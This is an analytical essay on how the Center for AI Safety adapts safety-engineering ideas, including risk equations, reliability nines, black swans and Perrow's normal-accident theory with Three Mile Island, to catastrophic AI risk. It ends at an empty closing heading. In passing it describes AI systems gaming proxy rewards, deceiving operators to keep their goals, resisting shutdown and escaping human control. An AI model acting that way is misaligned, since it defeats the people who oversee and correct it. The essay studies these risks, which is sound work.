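# Safety-engineering ideas in the Center for AI Safety's account of catastrophic AI risk

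## The texts and the basic terms

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a San Francisco nonprofit that studies large-scale risks from artificial intelligence and campaigns to reduce them. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, is a machine-learning researcher with a doctorate from UC Berkeley. His earlier work includes GELU, an activation function used in many neural networks, and MMLU, a leading test of language models. Since 2021, he and various co-authors have explained how AI could cause a catastrophe, partly by using ideas from safety engineering, the discipline that studies how accidents happen in hazardous systems and how to prevent them. Sociologists and engineers developed most of these ideas by studying nuclear plants, spacecraft and aircraft carriers.

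Two works contain the fullest version of the account. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, is written for a wide audience. Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) is a university textbook whose first chapter adapts the overview. Both deal with events that would devastate vast numbers of people and, at the extreme, with existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

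### Accident-focused safety research

AI researchers already had a literature on accidents when the borrowing from safety engineering began. This literature treats the danger from AI as unintended failure of machine-learning systems, which better engineering can reduce. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave this work an influential list of problems. It defines an accident as a case where a designer had some objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the resulting system did something harmful and unexpected. The paper classifies accidents by where in the process things went wrong, and illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

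The designer may have written down the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for moving a box will probably knock over a vase in its path, and a robot rewarded for an office free of messes might disable its own vision to avoid seeing any. The objective may also be right but impractical to check often. For example, the robot should throw out candy wrappers and put aside stray cellphones, but it cannot ask everyone in the office about every item. Even with a good objective, the learning can go wrong. The robot might try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet, or carry habits from the office to a factory floor where they are dangerous. Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments for each problem.

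Other writers started with hypothetical agents far more capable than any human. The standard example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which supposes that such an agent's goals differ from what people want and works out what it would do. Almost whatever its goals are, the agent has reason to gather resources and to stop anyone from switching it off, so the danger grows with its competence. Amodei and colleagues thought that discussing accidents did not require such extreme scenarios, and that relying on them could lead to imprecise speculation. The two approaches overlap, though. Amodei and colleagues also say that a wrong objective does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", which is more or less the superintelligence argument applied to a cleaning robot. The main difference is that they work with experiments on existing systems,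 while Bostrom reasons about a future agent.

The 2016 scheme covers less than the word "accident" suggests. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the problems with real-world cases and looks for aspects that current frameworks handle badly. It also interprets the "process" in which things go wrong, in the 2016 wording, as the technical process of designing the AI. Such a scheme has no obvious place for a manager who ignored a warning or a regulator who never asked for one. The CAIS texts use safety engineering largely to cover failures of this kind.

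### The borrowing, 2021 to 2024

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), the first of these texts, came from UC Berkeley, Google and OpenAI rather than CAIS. It revises and expands the 2016 list, which two of the paper's four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on. It sorts research into robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (identifying them), alignment (making systems pursue human values) and systemic safety (the wider setting in which people handle the systems). It takes from safety engineering an argument for starting early, citing a report for the US Department of Defense that put about 75% of the most critical safety decisions early in a system's development. It suggests that high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous technology with very few serious accidents, may operate future AI systems. It also draws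 its research areas as slices in a Swiss cheese model, which represents imperfect defenses stacked one behind another.

The same paper warns against borrowing safety methods from older technologies. Hendrycks and colleagues observed that methods for electromechanical hardware had not carried over to software, and they expected software methods to fail in turn on machine learning, where inscrutable learned weights determine the control flow instead of instructions written by a person. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeats the point and notes that the 2021 paper defines safety more broadly than the 2016 one, by including monitoring and systemic effects. The warning seems to apply mostly to techniques for checking code. Ideas about organizations and layers of defense depend much less on what the code looks like, and the later texts expanded those ideas.

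In 2022 Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside published a series of posts on an approach they called Pragmatic AI Safety. Drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow, the engineer Nancy Leveson and others, they argued that safety researchers should look at the whole system of people and technology, including incentives, regulation, social pressure and, above all, safety culture. Safety culture is the shared attitudes and habits that determine how seriously an organization takes safety. They also objected to the habit of asking what short chain of events would lead from a piece of research to preventing a disaster. They thought the question was well meant but excluded every indirect cause.

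In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) turned this outlook into a guide for researchers. They complained that the literature on existential risk from AI lacked a grounded discussion of risk, and they supplied definitions, a risk equation, a list of safe design principles, and a diagram, adapted from Leveson, of the controls around a hazardous operation. They then applied these terms to one research topic, anomaly detection (software that flags unusual behavior). They wrote that it reduces an operator's exposure to hazards, adds a layer of defense, and can trigger a fail-safe when a model encounters something unfamiliar. Used this way, the concepts classify research and help justify it, but they do not yet explain how a catastrophe would come about.

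The overview's three authors all gave CAIS as their affiliation. The overview uses the accident literature to explain why disasters happen in organizations that are trying to avoid them. It covers Perrow's theory, high-reliability organizations, safety culture and the Swiss cheese model, mostly in a single section on organizational risks. The textbook gives the same material a chapter of about sixty pages. Hendrycks adds several theories there that the overview leaves out or barely mentions, including Leveson's full accident model and drift into failure, a slow loss of safety through many small decisions that each seem reasonable.

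### Four sources of risk

In the overview, Hendrycks and colleagues divide catastrophic AI risk into four sources, each with a different kind of proximate cause. In the textbook, Hendrycks matches each source to a later chapter but acknowledges that the match is loose because many of the risks and frameworks cut across these divisions.

| Source of risk | Proximate cause | What happens | Textbook chapter |
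|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Someone uses AI to do large-scale harm, for example by engineering a pathogen | Governance |
| AI race | Environmental or structural | Competition pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe AI or to hand control to it | Collective Action Problems |
| Organizational risks | Accidental | Human factors and complex systems produce accidents where people develop or run AI | Safety Engineering |
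| Rogue AIs | Internal | People lose control of AI systems more intelligent than they are | Single-Agent Safety |

Safety engineering belongs mainly to the third row. Hendrycks and colleagues define that row partly as the accidents that would still happen with no malicious actor and no competitive pressure. In their AI example, researchers at OpenAI accidentally flipped the sign of a reward during a code cleanup. They were using the reward to train a model to write helpful, uplifting text, and overnight the model began to produce hate-filled and sexually explicit text. Under the 2016 scheme, this is an implementation error, and the remedy is to fix the code. An organizational reading adds the question of why nobody halted the run.

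The four sources are hard to separate in practice, as the overview's invented example of weak safety culture shows. A chief risk officer warns that an AI company's next model could help hackers. The other executives are unworried, and one of them points out that competitors do much less about safety. The company goes ahead, twice, and terrorists eventually use a model to steal nuclear and biological secrets. The neglect is organizational, but one of the excuses for it comes from the race, and the terrorists' theft is malicious use. The label "accidental" doesn't settle whether the organization caused the catastrophe or only failed to stop it.

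### Hazards, threats and failures

The CAIS texts share a few basic terms. A hazard is a source of potential harm, such as broken glass on a floor. A hazard does not always pose a risk. In the textbook, Hendrycks gives the example of a shark, which is a hazard but poses no risk if nobody goes in the water. A threat is a hazard with malicious or adversarial intent, such as a burglar trying the back door. A failure mode is a specific way a system could fail, such as a flat tire on a car.

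The textbook applies each term to AI. A rapidly changing environment is a hazard, because an AI might behave unpredictably in conditions unlike those of its training. Someone who deliberately contaminates the training data is a threat. An AI that pursues the wrong goals is a failure mode, although one that deceived its operators to keep those goals would look more like a threat.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also divide hazards into two kinds. Inherent hazards come from the system itself, like the dangerous materials in a chemical plant, while systemic hazards come from the social setting, including management and safety culture. Because both count as hazards, the same analysis can cover a careless company and a badly trained model.

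Safety engineers use accident models to explain how hazards turn into accidents, and the textbook sorts these models into two families. A component-failure model treats an accident as a chain of events that starts with a failed part or a human error. For example, if a water pump stops, an investigator might trace the failure back to a blown fuse, then to an overloaded circuit, and then to a shorted wire. Under this model, replacing the wire solves the problem.

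A systemic accident model treats an accident as a product of interactions and conditions across a whole system of people and technology. Hendrycks illustrates it with a crowded party where guests keep spilling their drinks. The organizer could ask everyone who dropped a glass last time to be more careful, but this component-failure remedy would probably not do much. A bigger room or a shorter guest list would work better, because crowding makes collisions likely no matter who is holding the glass. These changes would help even though crowding is not the "root cause" of any single spill in the way that the shorted wire is for the pump.

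According to Hendrycks's textbook, component-failure models can help identify hazards in some systems, but safety engineers largely consider them too simple and out of date. The objections are that accidents sometimes happen even when every part works, that causes can run in loops instead of lines, and that background conditions can matter more than the event that triggers an accident. An advertising system can create such a loop if it ranks ads by relevance and learns relevance from clicks, since ads at the top of the list get more clicks because of their position. If the system underestimates that effect, it may keep a poor ad in first place indefinitely, with each day's clicks seeming to confirm the choice.

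### Why a reliable system can be unsafe

Reliability is the probability that a system does what its designers intended, and safety is freedom from unacceptable harm. The two are nearly the same for a pump or a tire, but a reliable system can still be unsafe if its intended function is dangerous, either in itself or in a particular setting. Hendrycks and colleagues used nuclear weapons as their example in 2021. The weapons were a dependable technology throughout the Cold War, but misunderstanding and political turmoil among the people who controlled them brought the world close to disaster, which better warheads would not have prevented.

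A system can also fail without becoming unsafe. When an elevator's cable snaps, the elevator no longer works, but its passengers remain safe. Only the tension in the cables holds the brakes open, so when that tension is lost, the brakes clamp onto the rails and keep the cabin in place.

The distinction implies that AI systems will not necessarily become safe as they make fewer mistakes. A cleaning robot that games its reward is not making a mistake by its own objective, and a more capable robot would game it more dependably. An accurate model used by a careless company, or by two governments in a crisis, could resemble the warheads more than the pump. Fewer errors would still be welcome, but an error count measures reliability, not how much harm a system does when it works as intended.

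### Theory or toolkit

Hendrycks describes the borrowed ideas in two ways that are not quite consistent. The textbook's introduction presents its frameworks as "flexible conceptual tools" from which readers may choose. Its chapter on safety engineering makes the stronger claim that AI safety is "a special case of safety engineering". Tools can be used in any account of how AI might cause a catastrophe, including accounts that do not involve accidents. But if AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, the study of accidents should be able to explain AI catastrophe on its own.

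We can decide between these readings by examining the cases of borrowing, from Perrow's accident theory to the pressures behind the Challenger disaster. A distinct theory of catastrophe would need its own mechanism, a path from ordinary operation to disaster that does not depend on a terrorist, a race or a rogue AI. It would also need its own predictions, for instance that two companies with equally capable models, the same rivals and the same enemies face different odds of disaster if one has more complex operations. Finally, it would need its own remedies, which may be the hardest test to pass because so much safety advice is good advice on any theory. Tight security around a model makes sense whether the worry is thieves, spies or the model itself, so recommending it is not evidence for an accident theory. Advice to remove a safeguard because it makes the whole system harder to understand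 would be evidence for one.

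## Risk equations, nines of reliability and rare extreme events

The most general idea that CAIS borrowed is a piece of arithmetic. Safety engineers often define the risk from a hazard as the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do. *Safety Engineering*, the textbook chapter that holds most of the borrowed material, begins with this definition:

Risk = probability × severity

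A volcano that will almost certainly erupt poses little risk if nobody lives nearby, and a dormant volcano next to a city may pose little risk because it probably won't erupt. Hendrycks reasons the same way about an AI system that could seize control of critical infrastructure. The consequences could be catastrophic, but the risk also depends on how likely the system is to try. Showing that a model can do something dangerous is therefore not enough to establish that the risk is high.

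A system usually has several hazards, so its total risk is the sum of the risks from each. For a driver, these include faulty parts, bad weather and other people on the road. The sum is simple, but someone has to list the hazards and assess each one separately. Later in the same chapter, Hendrycks argues that risks to society amplify one another in ways nobody can fully predict. A war, for example, might push people to give AI systems more power in a hurry. An analyst could add "war plus AI" to the list, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Systemic accident models focus mainly on these interactions.

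### The disaster risk equation

Hendrycks then adds two factors that describe the people at risk. Exposure is the amount of contact they have with the hazard, and vulnerability is how easily it harms them. Take a wet floor. Its slipperiness determines the probability of a fall, and a marble floor makes a fall more severe than a carpeted one would. More people crossing the floor means more exposure, and frailer bones mean more vulnerability. Total risk is still a sum over hazards, but each term now has four factors:

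Risk = Σ (probability × severity × exposure × vulnerability)

The longer equation is useful because it suggests more remedies. People may be unable to make a virus less virulent, but they can wear masks to reduce exposure and get vaccinated to reduce vulnerability. Hendrycks does not intend the equation to be rigorous, and he and Mazeika called their earlier version "notional", with a multiplication sign that merely indicated interaction. On that reading, the equation supports the claim that reducing one factor reduces the risk, but not that halving any factor halves the risk, as it would if the factors were literally multiplied.

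Hendrycks's main AI example is proxy gaming, in which a system has a goal that only approximates what people want and scores well on it in a way they did not intend. A simple case is the office robot that disables its own vision to avoid seeing any mess. The probability that the robot finds and uses this trick falls if its goal comes closer to what people want. Severity depends on how much damage a blind robot can do, so designers can reduce it by limiting the robot's strength and access. Exposure falls if a monitor flags the odd behavior early. Vulnerability falls if the office depends less on the robot, such as when it keeps a human cleaner. If the monitor halved the time the robot works blind and the cleaner halved the harm from each hour, the risk would fall to a quarter, even if the robot's goal stayed the same.

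Assigning each measure to a single factor is a bit arbitrary. Hendrycks puts more accurate proxies under vulnerability, but they would also make gaming less likely, which seems to belong under probability. This hardly matters if the equation is used to prompt ideas. It matters more that the factors may not be independent for AI. A wet floor does not become harder to notice as it becomes more slippery, but a more capable system might find more tricks, do more damage with them and hide them better from a monitor, so a single change could raise probability, severity and exposure together.

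Hendrycks and Mazeika also use the factors to organize research. Robustness reduces vulnerability, monitoring reduces exposure, and alignment reduces the hazard. Systemic safety can reduce all three. The equation does not favor one account of catastrophe over another, since it can add together the risks from proxy gaming, terrorists and careless companies.

### When recovery is impossible

A common extension divides the result by ability to cope, the capacity to recover afterward. Good medical care, for example, lowers the risk from a wet floor because a broken hip heals sooner. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that ability to cope may be zero if people lose control of a powerful AI system. An existential catastrophe is permanent by definition, so they conclude the risk is limitless. Hendrycks calls such cases risks of ruin and describes the risk as astronomically large or infinite.

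An infinite result doesn't seem useful for making decisions. Suppose one AI project has a 10% chance of causing human extinction and another has a one-in-a-billion chance. Both risks come out as infinite, so the equation gives no reason to prefer the second project. Cutting the first project's chance from 10% to 1% would also leave its risk infinite. This conflicts with Hendrycks's advice, a few pages earlier, to aim for lower risk instead of zero risk. The division may also count the same thing twice, because permanence is a large part of what makes extinction so severe.

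The equation is notional, so there is no need to take the infinity literally. It reflects a sensible point. People usually make technology safer by learning from accidents, but they cannot learn from one that kills everyone, so safeguards against ruin have to work the first time. While people still have some ability to cope, it also makes sense to protect it, for instance by keeping a way to shut down every copy of a system. But when all the outcomes being compared are equally final, severity and recovery are the same for each, and only probability can distinguish them.

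### Nines of reliability

Engineers often express a high reliability as a number of nines. If a system succeeds with probability p, its number of nines is k = −log10(1 − p). At 99% reliability the chance of failure is 0.01, or 10 to the power −2, so k = 2. If each attempt carries the same independent chance of failure, the average wait for the first failure is 1/(1 − p) attempts, which equals 10 to the power k. Hendrycks gives these values for a self-driving car that makes one decision after another:

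| Chance of a correct decision | Nines (k) | Average number of decisions up to the first mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3 | 2 |
| 75% | 0.6 | 4 |
| 90% | 1 | 10 |
| 99% | 2 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 4 | 10,000 |

Raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the average number of decisions until a mistake by ten, while raising it from 50% to 75% only doubles that number, despite being a much larger gain in percentage points. Mistakes often come sooner than the average. A self-driving car with two nines of reliability (99%) has about a 63% chance of making a mistake within its first 100 decisions. Nines also don't measure severity, so a game-playing program and a self-driving car may both have three nines even though the car's mistakes can kill people.

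Hendrycks also applies the scale to human survival. If a system's failure would permanently destroy society, he reasons, the average time to failure is essentially the expected lifespan of civilization, and one more nine makes it ten times longer. Hendrycks and Mazeika say they are "simplistically supposing a Poisson process", in which the chance of catastrophe is the same every year, however long civilization has already lasted. If that chance is a small number λ, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−λt), and the average lifespan is 1/λ years. Reducing the annual risk from 1% to 0.1% therefore raises civilization's average lifespan from 100 years to 1,000.

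Hendrycks suggests making catastrophic risks negligible, for instance by keeping the chance of an existential catastrophe below 0.01% per century. That is four nines of reliability per century, and under the same assumption civilization would last at least a million years on average. The same goal is six nines per year, so a number of nines means little without a time period. This goal differs from the position in 2022, when Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that no level of reliability makes existential risks acceptable.

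The tenfold gain requires the improvement to last. If a 1% annual risk fell to 0.1% for only ten years and then returned to 1%, the average lifespan would rise from 100 years to about 109. AI also has to account for nearly all of the risk. If it accounted for 0.9 percentage points of the 1% and other threats for the remaining 0.1, a tenfold cut in the AI risk would give about 530 years, not 1,000. Finally, the rate has to stay constant, and it would rise if organizations gradually became less careful.

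Above all, the arithmetic of nines depends on the danger recurring. Many people who worry about AI picture a single transition to superhuman systems, which humanity either survives or does not. In that case, raising the chance of survival from 90% to 99% makes the expected future only 10% longer, and the next nine adds less than 1%. Extra nines would then have steeply diminishing returns, although Hendrycks and Mazeika say they do not. Accidents are better described as a recurring danger, because companies would operate dangerous systems year after year. The arithmetic therefore suits the organizational part of the CAIS account more than the part about rogue AIs.

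### Tail events and black swans

A tail event is a rare event with a very large impact, such as the 2008 financial crisis or the COVID-19 pandemic. Tail events occur only where event sizes have a long-tailed distribution, meaning that a few extreme cases can be vastly bigger than the rest. Income from music has a long tail, with the top 1% of artists earning about 77% of the revenue, but height does not. Nobody is 100 meters tall, so one more person hardly changes the average height of a crowd. To show how long tails affect risk, Hendrycks charts many minor events. Adding a single event with an impact of 10,000 raises the average impact from about 4 to about 14 but leaves the median at about 3. An analyst who collected the data before the big event would have badly underestimated the average and would have had no sign of the error.

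The idea of long tails comes closer than the other quantitative ideas to explaining how an ordinary accident becomes a catastrophe. In a long-tailed process, minor mishaps and disasters can start the same way and differ only in how far they spread. Hendrycks expects long tails where one part of a system can rapidly affect many others, and he thinks AI could create such a system if automated agents come to make decisions throughout society. One agent's mistake might then trigger harmful decisions by others, for example in the control of weapons. This is reason to suspect a long tail, but he offers no data on AI accidents that would show one. A long tail also describes only how unequal the outcomes are. To explain what makes an accident spread, CAIS relies on theories of accidents in complex systems.

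The essayist and former options trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb popularized the term "black swan" in his 2007 book *The Black Swan*. Europeans assumed that all swans were white until Dutch explorers saw black ones in Australia in 1697. For Taleb, a black swan is an event that lies outside normal expectations, has an extreme impact, and seems predictable once it has happened. Hendrycks borrows Taleb's example of a turkey that people feed and shelter every day. Each day seems to confirm that people are kind, until they take the turkey to the slaughterhouse. A risk estimate based on the turkey's experience would have been low, and more data of the same kind would have lowered it further.

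Hendrycks's definition of a black swan is looser than Taleb's. He counts any tail event that most people failed to predict, which includes COVID-19, even though epidemiologists had warned governments for years. Taleb refused to call the pandemic a black swan because it was so predictable. The looser definition has a practical advantage, since exercises such as red teaming, in which people look for ways to misuse or sabotage a system, can draw wider attention to dangers that somebody already knows about. But it also covers two problems that need different responses. Governments that ignored epidemiologists needed to listen and buy masks, whereas a danger that nobody has imagined calls for general caution, such as giving AI systems no more power than their tasks require.

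Hendrycks, paraphrasing the former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, writes that nobody should need evidence that a gun is loaded before declining to play Russian roulette. With tail risks, he argues, people should ask for evidence of safety instead. Waiting for more data may not help, because most new data will come from minor events. But Hendrycks admits that evidence of safety might be impossible to find. A strict version of the rule would have blocked the internet, which was also new, complex and highly connected. Applying the rule to AI therefore requires some further reason to think that AI is unusually dangerous, and dangers that nobody can yet describe don't provide one.

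### The lottery and the 0.01% goal

Hendrycks uses an invented lottery to show how rare losses can make cost-benefit analysis unreliable. The player loses $10,000 in 0.1% of plays and wins $15 in the rest, for an average gain of $4.985 per play (0.999 × 15 − 0.001 × 10,000). If the chance of losing is 0.3%, the average becomes a loss of $15.045. The bet breaks even at about 0.15%, so a player who cannot tell 0.1% from 0.2% does not know whether to play. Hendrycks calls the change from 0.1% to 0.3% tiny. It is only 0.2 percentage points, but it triples the chance of losing, and a threefold error would be modest when estimating the probability of an event that nobody has observed.

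Hendrycks concludes that it is unrealistic to estimate risk where black swans are possible, and quotes Taleb's description of the attempt as an "unscientific overestimation of the reach of scientific knowledge". This is awkward in a chapter that opens with a risk equation and a numerical goal. The equation is still useful as a checklist, since, as Hendrycks says, breaking a risk into factors helps even without exact values. For example, someone who doesn't know whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% or 0.3% can still be fairly confident that keeping an AI system away from the controls of a power grid reduces exposure.

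The goal of less than 0.01% per century is even harder to verify. Nobody could confirm it from experience, because it would take about 30,000 centuries without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the rate was that low. A theoretical calculation could also be wrong. If there is a 1% chance that it rests on a mistake, and the true risk in that case is 10%, this possibility alone contributes a risk of 0.1%, ten times the goal. The figure is therefore unsuitable as a test for a company to pass, although it can express an ambition.

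The lottery argument also applies to the case against deploying an AI system, since probabilities too uncertain to show that deployment is a good bet are also too uncertain to show that it is a bad one. Hendrycks favors caution because some mistakes are irreversible. That seems reasonable, but it relies on a principle about ruin that doesn't follow from the equation.

### Estimating AI risk with engineering methods

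Nuclear engineers have also had to estimate the chance of disasters that they had rarely or never seen. Their method, probabilistic risk assessment, breaks a disaster into smaller events whose probabilities are easier to estimate. A fault tree works backward from the disaster to the combinations of failures that could produce it. An event tree works forward from an initial failure, such as a loss of coolant, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the large-scale use of both to a 1975 US study of reactor safety.

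AI researchers have been trying to adapt such methods for some years. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and judged them useful but not sufficient for catastrophic AI risk. They thought fault trees and event trees might be too simple on their own, because a catastrophe could involve economic and political events as well as failed components.

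Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, add that a neural network does not divide neatly into components. Engineers can calculate a power grid's chance of failure from the failure rates of its generators, transformers and breakers. In aviation, similar analysis supports standards as strict as one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or nine nines per hour. Because a neural network has no such parts to test, Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors for broad ranges, using six levels of severity, from marginal harm to global catastrophe, and nine levels of likelihood, from at least one in ten down to less than one in a trillion. For a misuse scenario, an assessor might multiply the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse causes harm.

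Their tool then reports the highest risk level among the scenarios, whereas the textbook's equation would add the risks together. This stops mild scenarios from diluting a severe one, but a system with one severe scenario gets the same headline score as one with fifty severe scenarios, though a separate table shows how many there are. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that people are bad at telling very low probabilities apart, that two teams may not get the same results, and that the method cannot fully deal with unknown unknowns. When they described the tool, it was still a spreadsheet in early testing, and they had not published case studies.

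SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has gone further by estimating losses in dollars. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine kinds of cyberattack. They calculated the expected annual loss for each from the number of attackers, the attacks each one launches per year, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack. For seven of the nine, the estimated loss was higher with the AI systems of late 2025 than without AI.

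Most of the estimates of AI's effect came from a language model playing five different cybersecurity experts. Nine human experts also made estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack. Their probabilities were close to the language model's, but the model's figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The resulting estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. In the textbook's lottery, a factor of three was enough to turn a good bet into a bad one. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet.

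Cybercrime is also one of the easier cases, because it happens often and leaves records. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, says the method could also cover loss of control over AI, but validates it only on cyberattacks. Another companion, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), treats experts' probabilities as degrees of belief that modelers can update with new evidence. It considers such judgments crucial for alignment failures, where no historical data exist. These probabilities express informed opinion, unlike the failure rate of a pump, which is measured.

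Jackson and colleagues reached similar conclusions after a workshop with 22 experts. Small changes in uncertain inputs can produce very different results. Most models treat inputs as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Nobody can check a model of catastrophes that have not happened against past records, as insurers can with flood models. Jackson and colleagues include the CAIS overview in the field of catastrophic AI risk and describe most work in that field as still primarily qualitative.

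They are more hopeful about using models to rank safeguards. Two models may estimate very different annual losses and still agree on which safeguard would help most, which can be enough to choose a safeguard. Showing that a system is safe is harder, because any model covers only some of the possible scenarios. Its total may be only a lower bound on the real risk, while a goal such as less than 0.01% per century needs an upper bound.

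## Normal accidents and Three Mile Island

A risk model covers only the scenarios that somebody has thought of, and the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some technologies, unforeseen ones will inevitably cause accidents. Perrow began working on the idea in 1979, while writing a paper for the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984, with a new edition in 1999) extended the argument to chemical plants, aircraft, ships and other hazardous systems.

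Perrow's theory covers only system accidents, in which two or more failures, perhaps quite small ones, interact in a way that designers did not anticipate and procedures and training did not cover. He calls these accidents "normal" because they are inevitable, although they are rare, and compares them to death, which is normal for people although each person dies only once. His encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* distinguishes them from component-failure accidents, which are far more common and which people could prevent.

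### Complexity and coupling

Perrow traces system accidents to two properties. The first is interactive complexity, where parts of a system can affect one another in ways that operators don't expect and can't easily see. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in one place can cause trouble somewhere that seems unrelated. Feedback loops and indirect measurements also add complexity. Perrow calls an assembly line linear because a breakdown in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end.

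The other property, tight coupling, means that a system lacks slack. Its steps cannot be delayed, they have to happen in a fixed order, and the only backups are those that designers built in. A university is loosely coupled, since someone else can teach an absent professor's class and students can take many courses in a different order.

Perrow placed industries on a grid with these properties as its axes:

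| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing | Universities, research firms |

When part of a dam fails, people may be unable to stop the flood, but they can understand what went wrong, and better construction might have prevented it. A university has many unexpected interactions but has time to sort them out. Operators of a nuclear plant may face a situation they do not understand and have only minutes to respond.

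The two properties also require opposite kinds of management. A tightly coupled system needs central control, because events move fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system. In a complex system, operators need freedom to act on their own judgment, because only those closest to the equipment can make sense of a strange combination of small failures. Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for an organization to be both centralized and decentralized, although researchers who study high-reliability organizations disagree. He saw no clear solution except massive redesign, which would make the systems less efficient.

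### The accident at Three Mile Island

The plant had two separate loops of water. High-pressure water in the primary loop carried heat from the reactor core to the secondary loop, where water turned to steam and drove a turbine.

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps in the secondary loop stopped, probably because a cup or so of water had leaked from a seal and set off a false signal. Emergency pumps started, but maintenance workers had left two valves closed, which blocked the flow. A repair tag hanging from a switch hid one of the two lights that could have alerted the operators, who took eight minutes to discover the problem.

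The reactor shut itself down, but radioactive decay kept heating the core. Pressure rose in the primary loop, and a relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut. The primary loop lost about a third of its water through the valve over the next 140 minutes. According to *Book Review*, a summary of Perrow's book for an Ohio University course, all four failures (the pumps, the closed valves, the stuck valve and the misleading light) happened within the first thirteen seconds.

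The operators then made things worse by following their training. Pumps had begun to inject cold water into the core, but pressure was climbing in the pressurizer, a tank that absorbs shocks in the primary loop. If the tank filled, a shock could break the pipes, so the operators cut the injection back. But the core needed more water because its water was boiling away, and no instrument directly measured the level there. So many alarms were sounding that the operators had to turn some off, and at one point the computer's printout was an hour and a half behind events.

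About two hours into the accident, someone who had just arrived worked out what was wrong, but more than half of the core still melted. Hydrogen from the overheated fuel rods exploded 33 hours after the accident began. The containment building withstood the explosion, which raised the pressure inside to half of the building's design limit.

In the overview, Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate Perrow's theory with the maintenance tag, a vivid example of how a trivial object can matter in an emergency. The tag may even have been a safety measure. Reason's *Who Caused Three Mile Island?* reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had ordered the plant to tag out-of-service indicators, and that the tags were large enough to cover other parts of the panel. But the closed valves mattered less than the overview implies. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Perrow calls them the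 most blatant operator error, though he adds that they were "not, it is said, an important cause of the accident". The relief valve is a better example, because a stuck part, a misleading light and a sensible training rule combined to deprive the core of water.

### Was it a normal accident?

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins argues in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001) that even Perrow's main example does not fit the theory. He attributes the accident to management failures, particularly in communicating information. That explanation also works for many other disasters, and it takes the blame off front-line operators just as well as Perrow's does.

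Perrow's own article contains plenty of evidence for this view. In September 1977, the same kind of relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the injection of water. The reactor escaped damage, partly because it was running at about 9% of its capacity. An engineer at Babcock and Wilcox, which built both reactors, wrote a memo suggesting that the company warn other plants. The memo moved between departments for months. A manager finally told a colleague in passing that there was no problem, but the colleague was unsure which problem he meant. The warning reached other plants only after the accident at Three Mile Island. An engineer at another utility had also described almost the same sequence in a report that went to both the regulator and the manufacturer.

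Perrow replies that warnings like these stand out only in hindsight. Utilities were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and the manager's office gave the memo low priority because other matters seemed more urgent. Some of the manufacturer's experts also feared that its advice would make the pressurizer fill up. Their concern had some merit, since the new instructions issued after the accident proved dangerous at another plant within months and had to be changed again.

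Even so, Hopkins seems to have the stronger argument about this particular accident. One engineer had predicted the sequence, and most of it had already happened at another plant, so it is hard to call it unforeseeable. Perrow later conceded that people at all levels of the company did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. Perrow was more alarmed by the possibility that an accident would eventually have happened even if they had. Three Mile Island cannot confirm that possibility, because the plant was not well run.

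Hopkins also objects to the theory as a whole. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, he argues that it covers very few accidents, has little relevance to policy and relies on ill-defined concepts. The last complaint is serious because Perrow's grid gives no units for either axis, so an analyst who learns that a plant has had a strange accident can always decide that the plant must have been complex and tightly coupled. A good safety record doesn't count against the theory either because, as *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out, no period without a normal accident rules out a future one. In 1981 Perrow did forecast about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants within five years, but the forecast is difficult to score because people can disagree about what counts as a near accident.

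The weaker claim that complexity and coupling make accidents more likely would be easier to test. If it is true, plants with more of both should have worse safety records than simpler plants of the same kind. Perrow cites research in which Wolf and Berniker measured both properties in chemical plants and, by his account, found support for the theory. Such a comparison can't show whether accidents are inevitable, but it would be enough to justify making AI systems simpler or giving them more slack.

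### What CAIS kept and what it changed

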